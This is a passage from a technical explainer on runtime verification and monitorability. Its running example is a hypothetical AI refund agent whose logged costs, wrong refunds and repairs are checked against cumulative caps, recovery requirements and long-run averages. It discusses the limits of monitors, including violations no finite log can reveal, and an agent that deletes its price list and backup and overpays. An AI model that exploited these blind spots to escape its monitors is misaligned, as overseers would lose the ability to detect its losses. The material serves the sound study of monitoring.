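No log refutes any of them. Continue the log with one more wrong refund, then with repairs of everything outstanding, then with idle entries forever. A finite log contains only finitely many wrong refunds, so the repairs come to an end, and the resulting trace meets all four requirements. (The argument assumes that every wrong refund is repairable. A loss that nobody can reverse would refute recovery.)

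Of the four properties, a log can confirm only "the agent repairs a wrong refund at least once", which it does if it contains a repair. No log can confirm the other three, because any log could be followed by a wrong refund that the agent never repairs, and that would violate all three. Amjad and colleagues give the same argument for "every request is eventually acknowledged". Any log violates this property if it is followed by requests forever and satisfies it if it is followed by acknowledgements forever. They conclude that no runtime monitor is ever useful for this property.

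A log can't tell these three requirements apart, but they differ in strength. If every state is good from some time on, then good states recur forever. If good states recur forever, the agent repairs every wrong refund, because each one is gone by the next good state. Neither implication works in reverse:

- An agent that makes a mistake at every hundredth entry and repairs it at the next one keeps returning to good states, but never stays in them for good.
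- An agent that always makes a new mistake just before repairing the old one repairs every wrong refund. After its first mistake it is never in a good state again, because one wrong refund is always outstanding.

A log can confirm two requirements joined with "or" even when no log confirms either one alone. Amjad and colleagues point out that no log confirms "good states recur forever", and none confirms "from some time on, no state is good". But every trace satisfies one or the other, so even the empty log confirms that at least one holds.

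### Requirements that only say a bound exists

Requiring the total cost to be finite, with no number given, means that there must be some number B that the total never exceeds. For any particular B, this is a cumulative cap, which a log can refute. A log with a total of 50.2 refutes B = 50 but not B = 51, and when the total passes 51, B = 52 is still possible. An agent that loses money forever at a steady rate eventually exceeds every B, so it violates the requirement. But at any entry, its log has refuted only finitely many whole-number values of B, and the requirement would still be met if the total never exceeded one of the others.

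The shop could similarly require the agent to repair every wrong refund within some fixed number of entries, without saying how many. A log whose longest repair took 40 entries refutes every bound below 40 but no bound of 40 or more, so it doesn't refute the requirement as a whole, and neither does any other log. Nor can a log confirm the requirement, because later repairs could take 1,000 entries, then 2,000, and so on without limit.

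This requirement is stronger than eventual recovery. If the first repair takes 1 entry, the next 2, the next 3, and so on, the agent repairs everything, but no single bound covers all the repairs. The difference matters in distributed computing, where fairness is the assumption that no process waits forever for its turn. *Finitary Fairness* studies a version that also puts a fixed but unstated bound on the waiting. It argues that ordinary fairness is too weak to model fault-tolerant systems, citing Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's proof that processes without a common clock cannot be sure of reaching agreement under ordinary fairness if even one of them fails.

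In both examples, the requirement is an "or" of infinitely many safety properties, one for each possible bound. An "or" of two safety properties is still a safety property, because a trace that violates both has a bad prefix for each, and the longer prefix refutes both. With infinitely many, there may be no longest bad prefix, and then no finite log can refute them all.

"From some time on, every state is good" has the same structure, since it means there is a last bad state but doesn't specify when it occurs. If the shop pays in whole cents, "the total is finite" and "from some time on, every entry costs 0" are the same property, because a finite total can include only finitely many positive costs.

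### The hierarchy of Manna and Pnueli

The split into safety and liveness puts "the agent repairs a wrong refund at least once" in the same class as "good states recur forever", although a log can confirm one and not the other. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, proposed a finer classification. They start with a set of finite logs that count as good and ask how many prefixes of a trace belong to it. Suppose the good logs are those with a running average of at most 1%. This set gives rise to four properties of infinite traces:

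- Safety: every prefix is good, so the running average never exceeds 1%.
- Guarantee: at least one prefix is good, so the running average is at most 1% at some time.
- Recurrence: infinitely many prefixes are good, so the running average keeps returning to 1% or less.
- Persistence: all but finitely many prefixes are good, so from some time on the running average stays at 1% or less.

Other authors, including Boker and colleagues, call recurrence properties "response" properties, and guarantee properties are the same as co-safety properties. (Manna and Pnueli apologise to their readers for changing the names so often.)

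The negation of a safety property is a guarantee property, and vice versa. Recurrence and persistence properties are related in the same way. For instance, a trace violates "good states recur forever" exactly when every state is bad from some time on.

The classes also overlap, because every safety property and every guarantee property is both a recurrence and a persistence property. Some properties are both safety and guarantee properties, and for these, every trace has a prefix that shows whether the property holds. According to *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025), the temporal-logic formulas for these properties are exactly those that need no temporal operator except "at the next step". Such formulas can only describe a fixed number of entries at the start of the trace, as in "the first three entries cost 0".

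*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) describes two larger classes: obligation properties, which combine safety and guarantee properties, and reactivity properties, which combine recurrence and persistence properties. The earlier requirement that the agent pay order 17, but only after approval, is an obligation property.

Manna and Pnueli describe their hierarchy as in some sense orthogonal to the split into safety and liveness. You can't always tell from a property's class whether it has bad prefixes. For example, "good states recur forever, and the first entry has cost 0" is a recurrence property, but a record whose first entry has cost 0.2 refutes it.

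### Borel levels and alternating quantifiers

The four basic classes coincide with the two lowest levels of the Borel hierarchy, each of which has a Π side and a Σ side. Safety properties are Π₁, guarantee properties are Σ₁, recurrence properties are Π₂, and persistence properties are Σ₂. The subscript is one more than the number of alternations between "for all" and "there is" in a definition built from statements about finite logs. The letter is Π if the definition starts with "for all" and Σ if it starts with "there is".

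A log can refute a "for all" statement with one counterexample and confirm a "there is" statement with one example, which is why single statements of these kinds belong to the first level. For a second-level statement, a log can settle only individual instances. "There is a time N such that for all later times the state is good" is Σ₂. A bad state at entry 5,000 rules out every N before 5,000 but no others. "For every time N there is a later time at which the state is good" is Π₂. A good state at entry 5,000 confirms the statement for every N before 5,000 and leaves it open for the rest.

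*The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* gives the levels for limits on average payoffs, where higher is better. Applying them to costs means reversing the signs and swapping the upper and lower averages. The level then depends on which average the shop limits and whether it allows that average to equal c.

The lower average is at most c if, for every margin and every time N, there is a later time at which the running average is at most c plus the margin. "For every margin and every time" counts as a single "for all", so the property is Π₂. The upper average is at most c if, for every margin, there is a time N such that at all later times the running average is at most c plus the margin. This definition switches from "for all" to "there is" and back to "for all", so the property is Π₃.

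Hunter and colleagues write out the Π₃ condition for payoffs in the same way. They classify the payoff version of "the lower average is at most c" as Σ₂, but its definition begins with "for every", so it is Π₂.

The upper average is less than c if there is a positive margin and a time N such that the running average is at most c minus the margin at all later times. Because a single margin is enough, this property is only Σ₂, whereas an upper average of at most c is a third-level property.

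| Requirement | Pattern | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost is at most 50 | For all n | Π₁, safety |
| The agent repairs a wrong refund at least once | There is an n | Σ₁, guarantee |
| The agent repairs every wrong refund | For every wrong refund there is a later repair | Π₂, recurrence |
| Good states recur forever | For every N there is a later n | Π₂, recurrence |
| From some time on, every state is good | There is an N such that for all later n | Σ₂, persistence |
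| Total cost is finite | There is a B such that for all n | Σ₂, persistence |
| Every repair comes within some unstated number of entries | There is a k such that for all wrong refunds | Σ₂, persistence |
| Lower average is at most c | For every margin and N there is a later n | Π₂, recurrence |
| Upper average is less than c | There is a margin and an N such that for all later n | Σ₂, persistence |
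| Upper average is at most c | For every margin there is an N such that for all later n | Π₃ |
| Lower average is less than c | There is a margin such that for every N there is a later n | Σ₃ |

For c strictly between 0 and 1, no log refutes or confirms any requirement after the first two rows of the table. Requirements on the second and third levels are therefore equally impossible to refute. The levels describe what a proof has to establish. To prove that the upper average is at most c, an engineer has to find a suitable time N for every margin, however small.

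### The objection that nobody cares about infinite limits

One might object that a requirement about infinite limits is pointless because no shop runs forever. Edsger Dijkstra made a similar objection to fairness in his *Position Paper on "Fairness"* (EWD 1013). According to Lamport's commentary on it, Dijkstra argued that fairness is a meaningless requirement because nobody can verify it by observing a system for a finite time.

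Lamport objected to Dijkstra's argument by writing a parody, presented as an early draft of Dijkstra's paper, that replaced "fairness" with "termination" and changed almost nothing else. Schneider and Lamport (1988) published the objection in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*. They argued that no finite observation can refute the claim that a program terminates, so termination would also be meaningless by Dijkstra's standard.

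This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks termination is a meaningful requirement, as most computer scientists do. Someone could still answer that termination without a time limit is meaningless too. In his commentary, Lamport says the real argument for fairness, which the published reply left out, is that it is a useful concept for reasoning about concurrent systems.

Limits on long-run averages are useful in a similar way. They let the shop express a rate of loss without choosing a period over which to measure it, and they disregard a bad start. Boker and colleagues discuss a related measure, the shortest response time once one ignores any finite number of requests. They find it interesting because it reflects long-term performance and leaves out a finite number of outliers. An engineer who knows how the agent works may be able to prove that such a limit holds, even if nobody could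 prove it from a log.

Requirements that no log can refute also exclude systems that are safe only because they do nothing. Manna and Pnueli describe a specification that forbids two processes from using a shared resource at the same time but doesn't require that each process eventually get a turn. A system that never lets any process use the resource meets this specification. Similarly, a refund agent that rejects every claim meets any cumulative cap. The requirement "The agent eventually pays every valid claim" excludes that agent, although no log of rejected claims proves a violation.

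The objection is much stronger if the shop relies on the long-run average for protection. Suppose the agent makes one entry per second and wrongly pays $1,000 every time. After a billion entries, or about 32 years, it has lost a trillion dollars, and its log could still be the beginning of a trace with a long-run average of 0. A limit of 0.01 on the long-run average therefore allows any loss in a given quarter, from nothing to $1,000 per entry.

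## Degrees of monitorability and where each constraint falls

As long as the refund agent stays within its cap of 50, a monitor for the cap and a monitor for the long-run average both report "undecided". But the agent could break the cap within the next 51 entries, and the cap monitor would report it, whereas no number of further entries can settle the long-run average. A shop needs to tell these situations apart to decide whether a monitor is worth running.

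### Ugly prefixes

A prefix is ugly if no finite continuation can make it good or bad. A log with a total of 12 is neither good nor bad for the cap, but it isn't ugly, because later costs could make it bad. Every log is ugly for the limit on the long-run average. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart added the term "ugly" to the existing terms "good" and "bad".

Peled and Havelund point out in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability* that an ugly prefix stays ugly however the run continues. Once a monitor has read one, the operator can switch the monitor off without missing a verdict.

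Amjad and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of whole traces. They call a trace unmonitorable if it has neither a good nor a bad prefix, and they prove that a prefix is ugly exactly when all its continuations are unmonitorable. Every trace that stays within the cap is unmonitorable, since no log can confirm the cap. But no log is ugly for the cap, because every log has continuations that break the cap.

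### What "monitorable" requires

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) note in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* that there are still several competing definitions of monitorability. Under one of the earliest, which Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks gave in 2006, a property is monitorable after a particular log if some finite continuation of that log is good or bad. Ferguson and colleagues read this definition as a criterion for whether to continue monitoring.

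Calling a property monitorable without naming a log requires choosing which logs the condition must hold for. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) say in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that the more common choice is every log. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use this definition, under which a monitorable property has no ugly prefixes. The alternative, now often called weak monitorability, requires the condition to hold for at least one log. Aceto and colleagues think this is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks intended, because Pnueli and Zaks call a property non-monitorable only if there is no log after which it is monitorable.

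The two choices classify the property "entry 2 is an approval request, or good states recur forever" differently. A state is good if no wrong refund is outstanding. If entry 2 is an approval request, the log confirms the property. Otherwise, the property depends only on whether good states recur forever, and the log is ugly from then on. The property is therefore weakly monitorable but has ugly prefixes.

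Aceto and colleagues define monitorability by what a monitor can guarantee. They assume that a monitor reaches each verdict after a finite log and never retracts it. They require every monitor to be sound, meaning that its verdicts are never wrong. Soundness alone is not a useful guarantee, because a monitor that never reports anything is sound for every property. An informative monitor reaches a verdict on at least one trace, and a persistently informative one can still reach a verdict after any log. A monitor that is complete for violations reports every violation.

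These guarantees match the definitions based on prefixes:

| Condition on logs | Name | Guarantee in Aceto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Some log is good or bad | Weak monitorability | Informative |
| Every log can still become good or bad, if it isn't already | Monitorability in the sense of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart | Persistently informative |
| Every violating trace has a bad prefix | Safety | Complete for violations |
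| Every satisfying trace has a good prefix | Guarantee, or co-safety | Complete for satisfactions |
| Every trace has a good or a bad prefix | Strong monitorability | Complete |

The last row depends on traces being infinite. If they are, "entry 2 costs 0" has a complete monitor, which gives its verdict after reading entry 2. Aceto and colleagues also allow finite traces, in which case only trivial properties have a complete monitor. The empty log might be the whole run, so a complete monitor must give a verdict before reading any entries. Since it can't retract that verdict, it must give the same one for every trace.

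From here on, "monitorable" on its own means that no log is ugly.

### Which definition implies which

Amjad and colleagues arrange these definitions in a lattice, with machine-checked proofs. The strongly monitorable properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. Every safety or guarantee property is an obligation property (a finite combination of the two kinds). Every obligation property is monitorable, and every monitorable property is weakly monitorable. None of these implications works in reverse.

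A safety property has no ugly prefixes. Suppose a log were ugly. It would not be good, so some continuation would violate the property, and by the definition of safety that violating trace would have a bad prefix. If the bad prefix is no longer than the log, the log itself is bad. If it is longer, the log has a finite continuation that is bad. Both cases contradict the assumption that the log is ugly.

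Joining two monitorable properties with "and" gives another monitorable property. We can extend any log until it is good or bad for the first property. If it is bad, it is bad for the pair. If it is good, we can extend it until it is good or bad for the second property, which settles the pair. This argument does not work when joining infinitely many properties. "The agent makes at least i repairs" is monitorable for every number i, because i more repairs would confirm it. Together, these properties require infinitely many repairs, which no finite log can confirm or refute.

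Joining two weakly monitorable constraints with "and" can produce one that is not weakly monitorable. One example is the pair "entry 2 is an approval request, or good states recur forever" and "entry 2 is not an approval request, or good states recur forever". A log whose second entry is an approval request confirms the first constraint, and a log with any other second entry confirms the second. Together they require that good states recur forever, and every log is ugly for that requirement.

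Amjad and colleagues also show how to construct monitorable properties that are not obligation properties. They take a property that is not an obligation property, such as "good states recur forever", and add a new kind of log entry that satisfies the property outright. An example is "good states recur forever, or a person eventually switches the agent off". Any log can continue with someone switching the agent off, which confirms the property, so no log is ugly. But if nobody ever switches the agent off, no log can show whether it satisfies the property.

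### Nine classes of requirement

*On monitoring linear temporal properties* (Havelund and Peled, 2023) classifies properties by whether a log can refute every violation, only some, or none, and whether it can confirm every satisfying trace, only some, or none. Combining the answers gives nine classes, described with abbreviations such as AFR for "always finitely refutable" and NFS for "never finitely satisfiable". In the table below, the rows show refutation and the columns show confirmation.

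| | Always confirmable | Sometimes confirmable | Never confirmable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always refutable** | Entry 2 costs 0 | Entry 1 is an approval request, or every entry costs 0 | The total is at most 50 |
| **Sometimes refutable** | The agent pays order 17, but only after approval | Entry 2 costs 0, and either entry 1 is an approval request or good states recur forever | The total is at most 50, and good states recur forever |
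| **Never refutable** | The agent repairs a wrong refund at least once | Every entry costs 0, or the agent eventually refunds order 17 | The long-run average is at most 0.01 |

The top row contains the safety properties and the left column the guarantee properties, so every property in those five classes is monitorable. In the bottom right class, every log is ugly. The other three classes contain both monitorable and non-monitorable properties. Havelund and Peled recommend running monitors even for the non-monitorable properties in these three classes, since a verdict is possible at the start even if some logs later rule it out. They call such properties "weakly monitorable", a narrower sense of the term than usual because it excludes every property without ugly prefixes.

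Gorostiaga and Sánchez point out in *General Monitorability of Totally Ordered Verdict Domains* that a requirement that every trace meets, or that no trace meets, falls into several classes at once. The classes are disjoint only if one ignores such requirements. For example, a requirement that every trace meets has no violations, so it is true both that a log reveals all of its violations and that a log reveals none of them.

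The shop's basic constraints fall into the classes as follows:

| Requirement | Refutable | Confirmable | Ugly logs | Strongest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost is at most 50, with no end date | Always | Never | None | Safety |
| Total cost of the first 10,000 entries is at most 50 | Always | Always | None | Strongly monitorable |
| The agent repairs a wrong refund at least once | Never | Always | None | Guarantee |
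| Good states recur forever | Never | Never | All | Not even weakly monitorable |
| Long-run average is at most 0.01 | Never | Never | All | Not even weakly monitorable |
| Total cost is less than 50, and costs can be arbitrarily small | Sometimes | Never | None | Monitorable, but not an obligation property |

A monitor for the cap on the first 10,000 entries always reaches a verdict by entry 10,000 and can reach it sooner. If the total is 12 at entry 9,962, the remaining 38 entries can add at most 38, so the monitor can already confirm that the cap holds.

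The strict cap in the last row has no ugly logs, because any log with a total below 50 could still reach 50. Even so, the strict cap is further from being a safety property than it looks. Someone reading a log can keep a running guess about whether an obligation property holds by assuming that each safety part holds until the log refutes it, and that each guarantee part fails until the log confirms it. Since there are finitely many parts, the guess changes only finitely often and ends up correct.

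No method of guessing works like this for the strict cap. Once the total has passed 49, the agent can spend nothing until the guess is "the total stays below 50". It can then repeatedly spend half of what remains until the guess is "the total reaches 50 in the limit", and then spend nothing again. So the guess either settles on the wrong answer or keeps changing forever.

### Three mixed requirements

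Suppose the shop combines the open-ended cap with repeated recovery: the total must be at most 50, and good states must recur forever. This requirement is monitorable, because after any log the agent could still break the cap. But a broken cap is the only violation the monitor can report. If the agent wrongly pays $200 at entry 100, never repairs it and idles from then on, its total stays at 0.2. The agent has violated the requirement, but the monitor reports "undecided" forever.

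Aceto and colleagues discuss a similar requirement, that failure never occurs and success eventually does. This requirement has a persistently informative monitor, since a failure is always possible, but no monitor can report every violation.

The same trick, adding a prohibition that the agent could always break, makes any requirement monitorable. "The long-run average is at most 0.01" has only ugly logs, but "the long-run average is at most 0.01, and the agent never refunds order 17 twice" has none. The addition does not help the shop detect a high average. Monitorability in the standard sense therefore guarantees only that some verdict remains possible, and the shop has to check separately whether that verdict concerns the part of the requirement it cares about.

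Now suppose the cap covers only the first 10,000 entries, while good states must still recur forever. At the start, a log can refute this requirement by breaking the cap. If the cap is intact after entry 10,000, only the recurrence requirement remains, so the log and all its continuations are ugly. The requirement is therefore weakly monitorable but not monitorable. The log can also become ugly before entry 10,000. For example, if the total is 12 at entry 9,962, too few entries remain for the agent to break the cap. Havelund and Peled give an algorithm that checks during the run whether any verdict is still possible and stops monitoring when none is.

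This requirement and the combination with the open-ended cap both belong to "sometimes refutable, never confirmable", one of the nine classes. You can't tell from the class alone whether a requirement has ugly logs.

The parts of a requirement can also interact. Suppose a smaller shop gives its agent a budget of $100 to cover both wrong refunds and the fees for repairing them, and no money ever returns to this budget. The agent must stay within the budget and eventually repair every wrong refund. The log shows that the agent has spent $96 and that one wrong refund still needs repair, which will cost $5.

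The log doesn't refute the budget limit, because the agent could stop spending. It doesn't refute eventual recovery either, because the agent could pay for the repair. But paying would bring the total to $101, so every continuation violates one requirement or the other, which makes the log a bad prefix for the two together. Separate monitors for the two requirements will both report "undecided", and if the agent idles, neither will ever report the violation.

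### The safety part of each requirement

The safety closure of a requirement, meaning the traces that no log refutes, is the part that a monitor can enforce by looking for bad prefixes. The liveness property that completes the decomposition is the part that the monitor leaves out:

| Requirement | Safety part | Liveness part |
|---|---|---|
| Total is at most 50, and good states recur forever | Total is at most 50 | Good states recur forever |
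| Total of the first 10,000 entries is at most 50, and good states recur forever | Total of the first 10,000 entries is at most 50 | Good states recur forever |
| Spending on losses and repairs is at most $100, and the agent repairs every wrong refund | At every step, money spent plus the cost of outstanding repairs is at most $100 | The agent repairs every wrong refund |
| Total is less than 50, and costs can be arbitrarily small | Every running total is less than 50 | The total is not exactly 50 |
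| Long-run average is at most 0.01 | No restriction | Long-run average is at most 0.01 |

In the third row, the safety part is stricter than the original budget limit. A log can be extended to a satisfying trace only if the agent has enough money left for all outstanding repairs. If the agent has enough, it can pay for them and then idle. A monitor that adds outstanding repair costs to the money already spent gets $101 for the log above and reports a violation immediately.

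Taking the safety part of each requirement separately misses this stricter limit. The budget limit is its own safety part, and the safety part of eventual recovery restricts nothing, so combining them gives only the budget limit. Amjad and colleagues prove the general rule for good prefixes, and reversing it gives the rule for bad ones. The safety part of "P or Q" is the two safety parts joined by "or", but the safety part of "P and Q" can be stricter than the two joined by "and".

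For the long-run average, the safety part is the set of all traces. The decomposition is still correct, but the whole requirement is in the liveness part, so the monitor has nothing to check.

The same thing happens if one treats the average as a number. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (2025) gives the safety closure of a quantity Φ on a trace w as

SafetyCl(Φ)(w) = inf over prefixes u of w of sup over continuations w′ of Φ(uw′).

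The ceiling for a prefix is the highest value that any continuation could give. A quantity's safety closure on a run is the greatest lower bound of the ceilings for that run's prefixes, and every quantity is the smaller of its safety closure and a liveness property.

If Φ is the budget remaining after the whole run, the ceiling after each log is the budget left at that point, because the agent can keep all of it by idling. The closure then equals Φ, so the ceilings determine Φ completely. If Φ is instead the long-run average of costs between 0 and 1, the ceiling is 1 after every log. The closure is therefore the constant 1, which adds nothing to the fact that no entry costs more than 1.

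### How hard it is to decide monitorability

A short argument shows whether ugly logs exist for the requirements above, but for a long formula in temporal logic, an engineer would want a computer to decide. Havelund and Peled's method uses two automata that read the log together. One enters a dead state when no continuation of the log can be good, and the other when no continuation can be bad. The property has an ugly log exactly when some log puts both automata in their dead states.

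A property is non-monitorable if a single log can take both automata to their dead states, leaving neither verdict possible. Showing that each automaton can reach its dead state on some log is not enough, because the logs may differ. In one of their examples, only a good verdict remains possible if event r comes before event p, and only a bad verdict if p comes before r. No log rules out both verdicts, so the property is monitorable.

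The two automata can have a number of states that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A more memory-efficient search needs only exponential memory, and Havelund and Peled prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. Deciding whether a formula is a liveness property is equally hard, while deciding whether it is a safety property is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough. Havelund and Peled think this complexity is often acceptable because formulas tend to be short and the check runs only once, before monitoring starts.

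Quantitative automata can express a limit on the long-run average, which temporal logic can't. Such an automaton is safe if it defines the same quantity as its safety closure, but for long-run averages no algorithm can decide in general whether two automata define the same quantity. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* instead reduces the safety question to whether an automaton gives every trace the same value, which an algorithm can decide. Boker and colleagues leave open whether every deterministic automaton for a long-run average splits into deterministic safety and liveness parts.

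### Verdicts beyond refuted, confirmed and undecided

Even when a log will never settle a requirement, a monitor could give a more useful verdict than "undecided". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed splitting that verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the requirement would hold if the run stopped now. The monitor may revise these verdicts later.

A monitor that can revise its verdicts always has something to report. Some authors therefore count every property as monitorable, but Ferguson and colleagues call this a minority position. Aceto and colleagues object that this definition includes properties for which no sound monitor ever reaches a final verdict.

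Presumptive verdicts can also depend on when the record happens to end. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that alternates between on and off. The verdict on "the light is on infinitely often" is "presumably true" if the light was on at the last observation and "presumably false" if it was off. Similarly, if the refund agent makes a mistake at every hundredth entry and repairs it at the next one, a manager who stops the log at entry 5,000 gets "presumably false" for "good states recur forever". Stopping at entry 5,001 gives "presumably true", although the agent's long-run behaviour is the same.

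Robust linear temporal logic takes a different approach and grades how badly a trace violates a requirement. Suppose the shop requires that every state is good. The robust version asks four questions, from the strictest to the weakest:

- Is every state good?
- Is every state good from some time on?
- Do good states recur forever?
- Is at least one state good?

In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues built monitors that return yes, no or undecided for each question, where a yes or no is final. If the agent starts in a good state and then makes a wrong refund, the monitor returns "no" for the strictest question and "yes" for the weakest. The two questions in between stay undecided forever, because no log is enough to answer them.

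The approach was tested on 97 formulas based on a survey of common software requirements. In ordinary temporal logic, 43 of them (44%) were not monitorable. The monitor for each of these had a single state, so it output "undecided" for every input. In the robust version of the logic, all 97 were monitorable.

But the robust version uses a weaker standard for "monitorable": after any log, some continuation must settle at least one of the four answers. For "good states recur forever", the three stricter questions are all equivalent to the original, and the weakest is whether a good state occurs at least once. A log can settle only the weakest. An agent whose first entry is harmless gets a "yes" immediately and keeps it even if it never repairs a mistake. The verdict is correct that the log contains a good state, but it gives no information about whether good states will recur.

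The extra answers do carry information, since the robust monitor could produce more distinct outputs than the ordinary one for 76 of the 97 formulas. For the 54 formulas monitorable in both versions, the robust monitors were on average about 1.5 times as large. Mascle and colleagues also found formulas that are not monitorable in the robust version. One is the negation of "good states recur forever", for which all four questions coincide and no log is enough to settle any of them.

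The verdict can also be a number, with the question being which values a log can rule out. Gorostiaga and Sánchez extend the nine classes this way, asking whether logs can rule out all, some or none of the values above the true one, and likewise for those below it. With only two possible values, ruling out one confirms the other, but with infinitely many, a log may never confirm the true value even if it eventually rules out each of the others. For example, if an agent loses $200 at every hundredth entry forever, its log eventually rules out each finite total loss, but never confirms that the total is infinite.

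## What a model of the system or a known end date adds

So far, a log has counted as a bad prefix only if every sequence of entries one could write after it violates the requirement. No log refutes the limit on the long-run average, because the agent could always behave perfectly from the next entry onwards. An engineer who knows that this agent can't do so has fewer continuations to consider, so some undecided logs become good or bad.

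### Monitoring under an assumption

*Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) defines an assumption A as the set of traces that the monitor may encounter. The assumption can come from knowledge of the system, its environment or another monitor's results. A log refutes a property under A if every continuation that stays within A violates the property, and confirms it under A if every such continuation satisfies it. The property is monitorable under A if every log possible under A has a finite continuation, also possible under A, that refutes or confirms the property. If A contains all traces, this is the same as the earlier definition, which requires that no log is ugly.

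A property is a safety property relative to A if every trace in A that violates it has a prefix that refutes it under A. It is a guarantee property relative to A if every trace in A that satisfies it has a prefix that confirms it under A. The paper's main theorem is that any property built from finitely many of these with "and", "or" and "not" is monitorable under A.

An assumption can make a non-monitorable property monitorable. The paper's example is "every request is eventually acknowledged", which here becomes "every wrong refund is eventually followed by a repair". Every log is ugly for this property. Suppose, however, that the repair tool locks up permanently if the agent makes a second wrong refund before repairing the first. Two wrong refunds with no repair between them then refute the property, and they could follow any log, so no log is ugly. The monitor still misses some violations.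 If the agent makes one wrong refund and then idles forever, the tool never locks up, so a repair remains possible at every step.

An assumption can also make a monitorable property unmonitorable. The property "the long-run average is at most 0.01, and the agent never refunds order 17 twice" has no ugly logs only because a second refund of order 17 always remains possible. If the payment provider blocks duplicate refunds, only the average remains in question, so every log is ugly. The shop loses nothing, because the only violation the monitor could have reported was a second refund, which the provider already prevents.

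Henzinger and Saraç show that a safety property under an assumption A remains one under every stricter assumption. If a log refutes the property under A, it also refutes it under any stricter assumption that still allows the log, because fewer continuations remain and all of them violate the property.

Uncertainty about which of two models is right can also prevent a verdict. Suppose good states recur forever after a restart in one model but not in the other. A log with a restart settles whether good states recur forever if the monitor assumes just one of the models, but not if it must allow for both.

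Assumptions can also reduce the memory a monitor needs. A monitor needs two counters to check that refunds never exceed approvals and that approvals never exceed claims. If another system already guarantees that approvals never exceed claims, one counter is enough.

Any property becomes a safety property under some assumption, but that assumption may be useless. The construction in the paper splits the property into a safety part and a liveness part, L, and assumes that the trace lies in L. For "good states recur forever", L is the property itself, so the monitor would have to assume what it is supposed to check. A useful assumption has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

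### A state that the agent cannot leave

Suppose an engineer has found that the refund agent is always in one of three states:

- Normal: the agent pays correct refunds, at a cost of 0 per entry.
- Overpaying: the agent uses an old price list and wrongly pays $200 per entry, a cost of 0.2.
- Locked: the agent has deleted the price list and its backup, and wrongly pays $500 per entry, a cost of 0.5.

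The agent can stay in any state, move back and forth between normal and overpaying, and move from overpaying to locked. It can never leave the locked state. A monitor can read the current state from the cost of the latest entry.

The shop requires a long-run average of at most 0.1. Suppose the log has n entries with a total cost of S, and the agent has just entered the locked state. After m more entries the running average is (S + 0.5m)/(n + m), which tends to 0.5 as m grows, whatever S and n are. The first entry with a cost of 0.5 therefore refutes the limit under this model. It also refutes eventual recovery, if recovery means returning to the normal state after every departure from it.

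With a model of the system, a record can refute a limit long before the running average is high. Suppose the agent makes a million clean entries, overpays once and then becomes locked. At the first locked entry, the running average is about 0.0000007. It passes 0.1 only after about 250,000 locked entries, and even that average would refute nothing without the model.

The model doesn't turn either requirement into a safety property. An agent that overpays forever has an average of 0.2 and never recovers, but it could return to normal after any log. How much a log can refute depends on the limit:

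| Limit on the long-run average | What a log can show under the model |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Refutes the limit if the agent becomes locked, but not if it overpays forever |
| At least 0.2 but below 0.5 | Refutes every violation, because only a locked agent can exceed the limit |
| 0.5 or more | Confirms the limit before the first entry |

Knowing more about the agent can change the result for eventual recovery but not for the limit on the average. Suppose we know that the agent never overpays for more than ten entries in a row. An agent that fails to recover must then become locked, so every violation of eventual recovery has a bad prefix. But an agent that forever repeats ten overpaying entries and one normal entry has an average of 2/11, or about 0.18, which exceeds the limit of 0.1, and no log of its behaviour refutes that limit.

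### The best average still within reach

The same reasoning works for any model with finitely many states. A strongly connected component is a group of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The normal and overpaying states form one component, and the locked state is a component by itself.

Within a component, the agent can always travel to the cycle of states with the lowest average and repeat it forever. Getting there takes finitely many steps, which don't affect the long-run average. The lowest average the agent can still reach is therefore the same everywhere in a component, and it can rise only when the agent moves to another component, from which the agent can't return. In the example, it is 0 until the agent becomes locked and 0.5 from then on. A monitor can refute "the average is at most 0.1" as soon as this lowest average exceeds 0.1.

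Boker and colleagues use this to construct the safety closure of a limit-average automaton, a quantitative automaton whose value is the long-run average of the numbers on its transitions. They replace the number on each transition with the best value still reachable from the state the transition leads to. They treat the highest value as best, so where lower is better, one takes the lowest. The closure of the long-run average, which was constant without a model and so left the monitor nothing to check, can now change at each move between components.

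The tool QuAK computes the closure. According to Chalupa and colleagues, it finds the best reachable average with Karp's algorithm, which searches a graph for the cycle with the highest average weight. The whole construction takes polynomial time, but checking whether a limit-average automaton is safe can be much harder.

*Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* applies QuAK to a device that can never leave high-power mode if it starts there. A run that stays in low-power mode forever has an average consumption of 2, but its safety closure, the lowest upper bound that finite records of the run can put on the average, is 4. A finite record of this run can therefore refute "the average is at least 5" but not "the average is at least 3", though both claims are false. QuAK returns this run as evidence that the average isn't a safe quantity for the device.

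### A run with a known end

An end date is also an assumption about the future. If the shop will shut the agent down after entry T, we can tell by entry T whether the agent has met any given requirement on the first T entries, because there will be no later entries to change the answer.

A log can refute a limit on the final total before the end date T, even when repairs subtract from the total. Suppose T is entry 1,000, the net total must then be at most 50, and each entry changes it by at most 1. At entry 900 the net total is 160. Even if the agent only makes repairs from then on, it can remove at most 100 and finish at 60, so the log already refutes the requirement.

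In general, a log of n entries with a net total of Sₙ refutes this requirement if

Sₙ > 50 + (T − n)

and confirms it if

Sₙ ≤ 50 − (T − n).

The undecided range between these bounds narrows by 2 at every entry:

| Entry | Refuted if the net total is above | Confirmed if the net total is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 150 | −50 |
| 950 | 100 | 0 |
| 990 | 60 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Without an end date, no log can refute this requirement, and a distant end date helps little. If T is a million and the net total is 160 at entry 900, the system still has 999,100 entries in which to remove 110.

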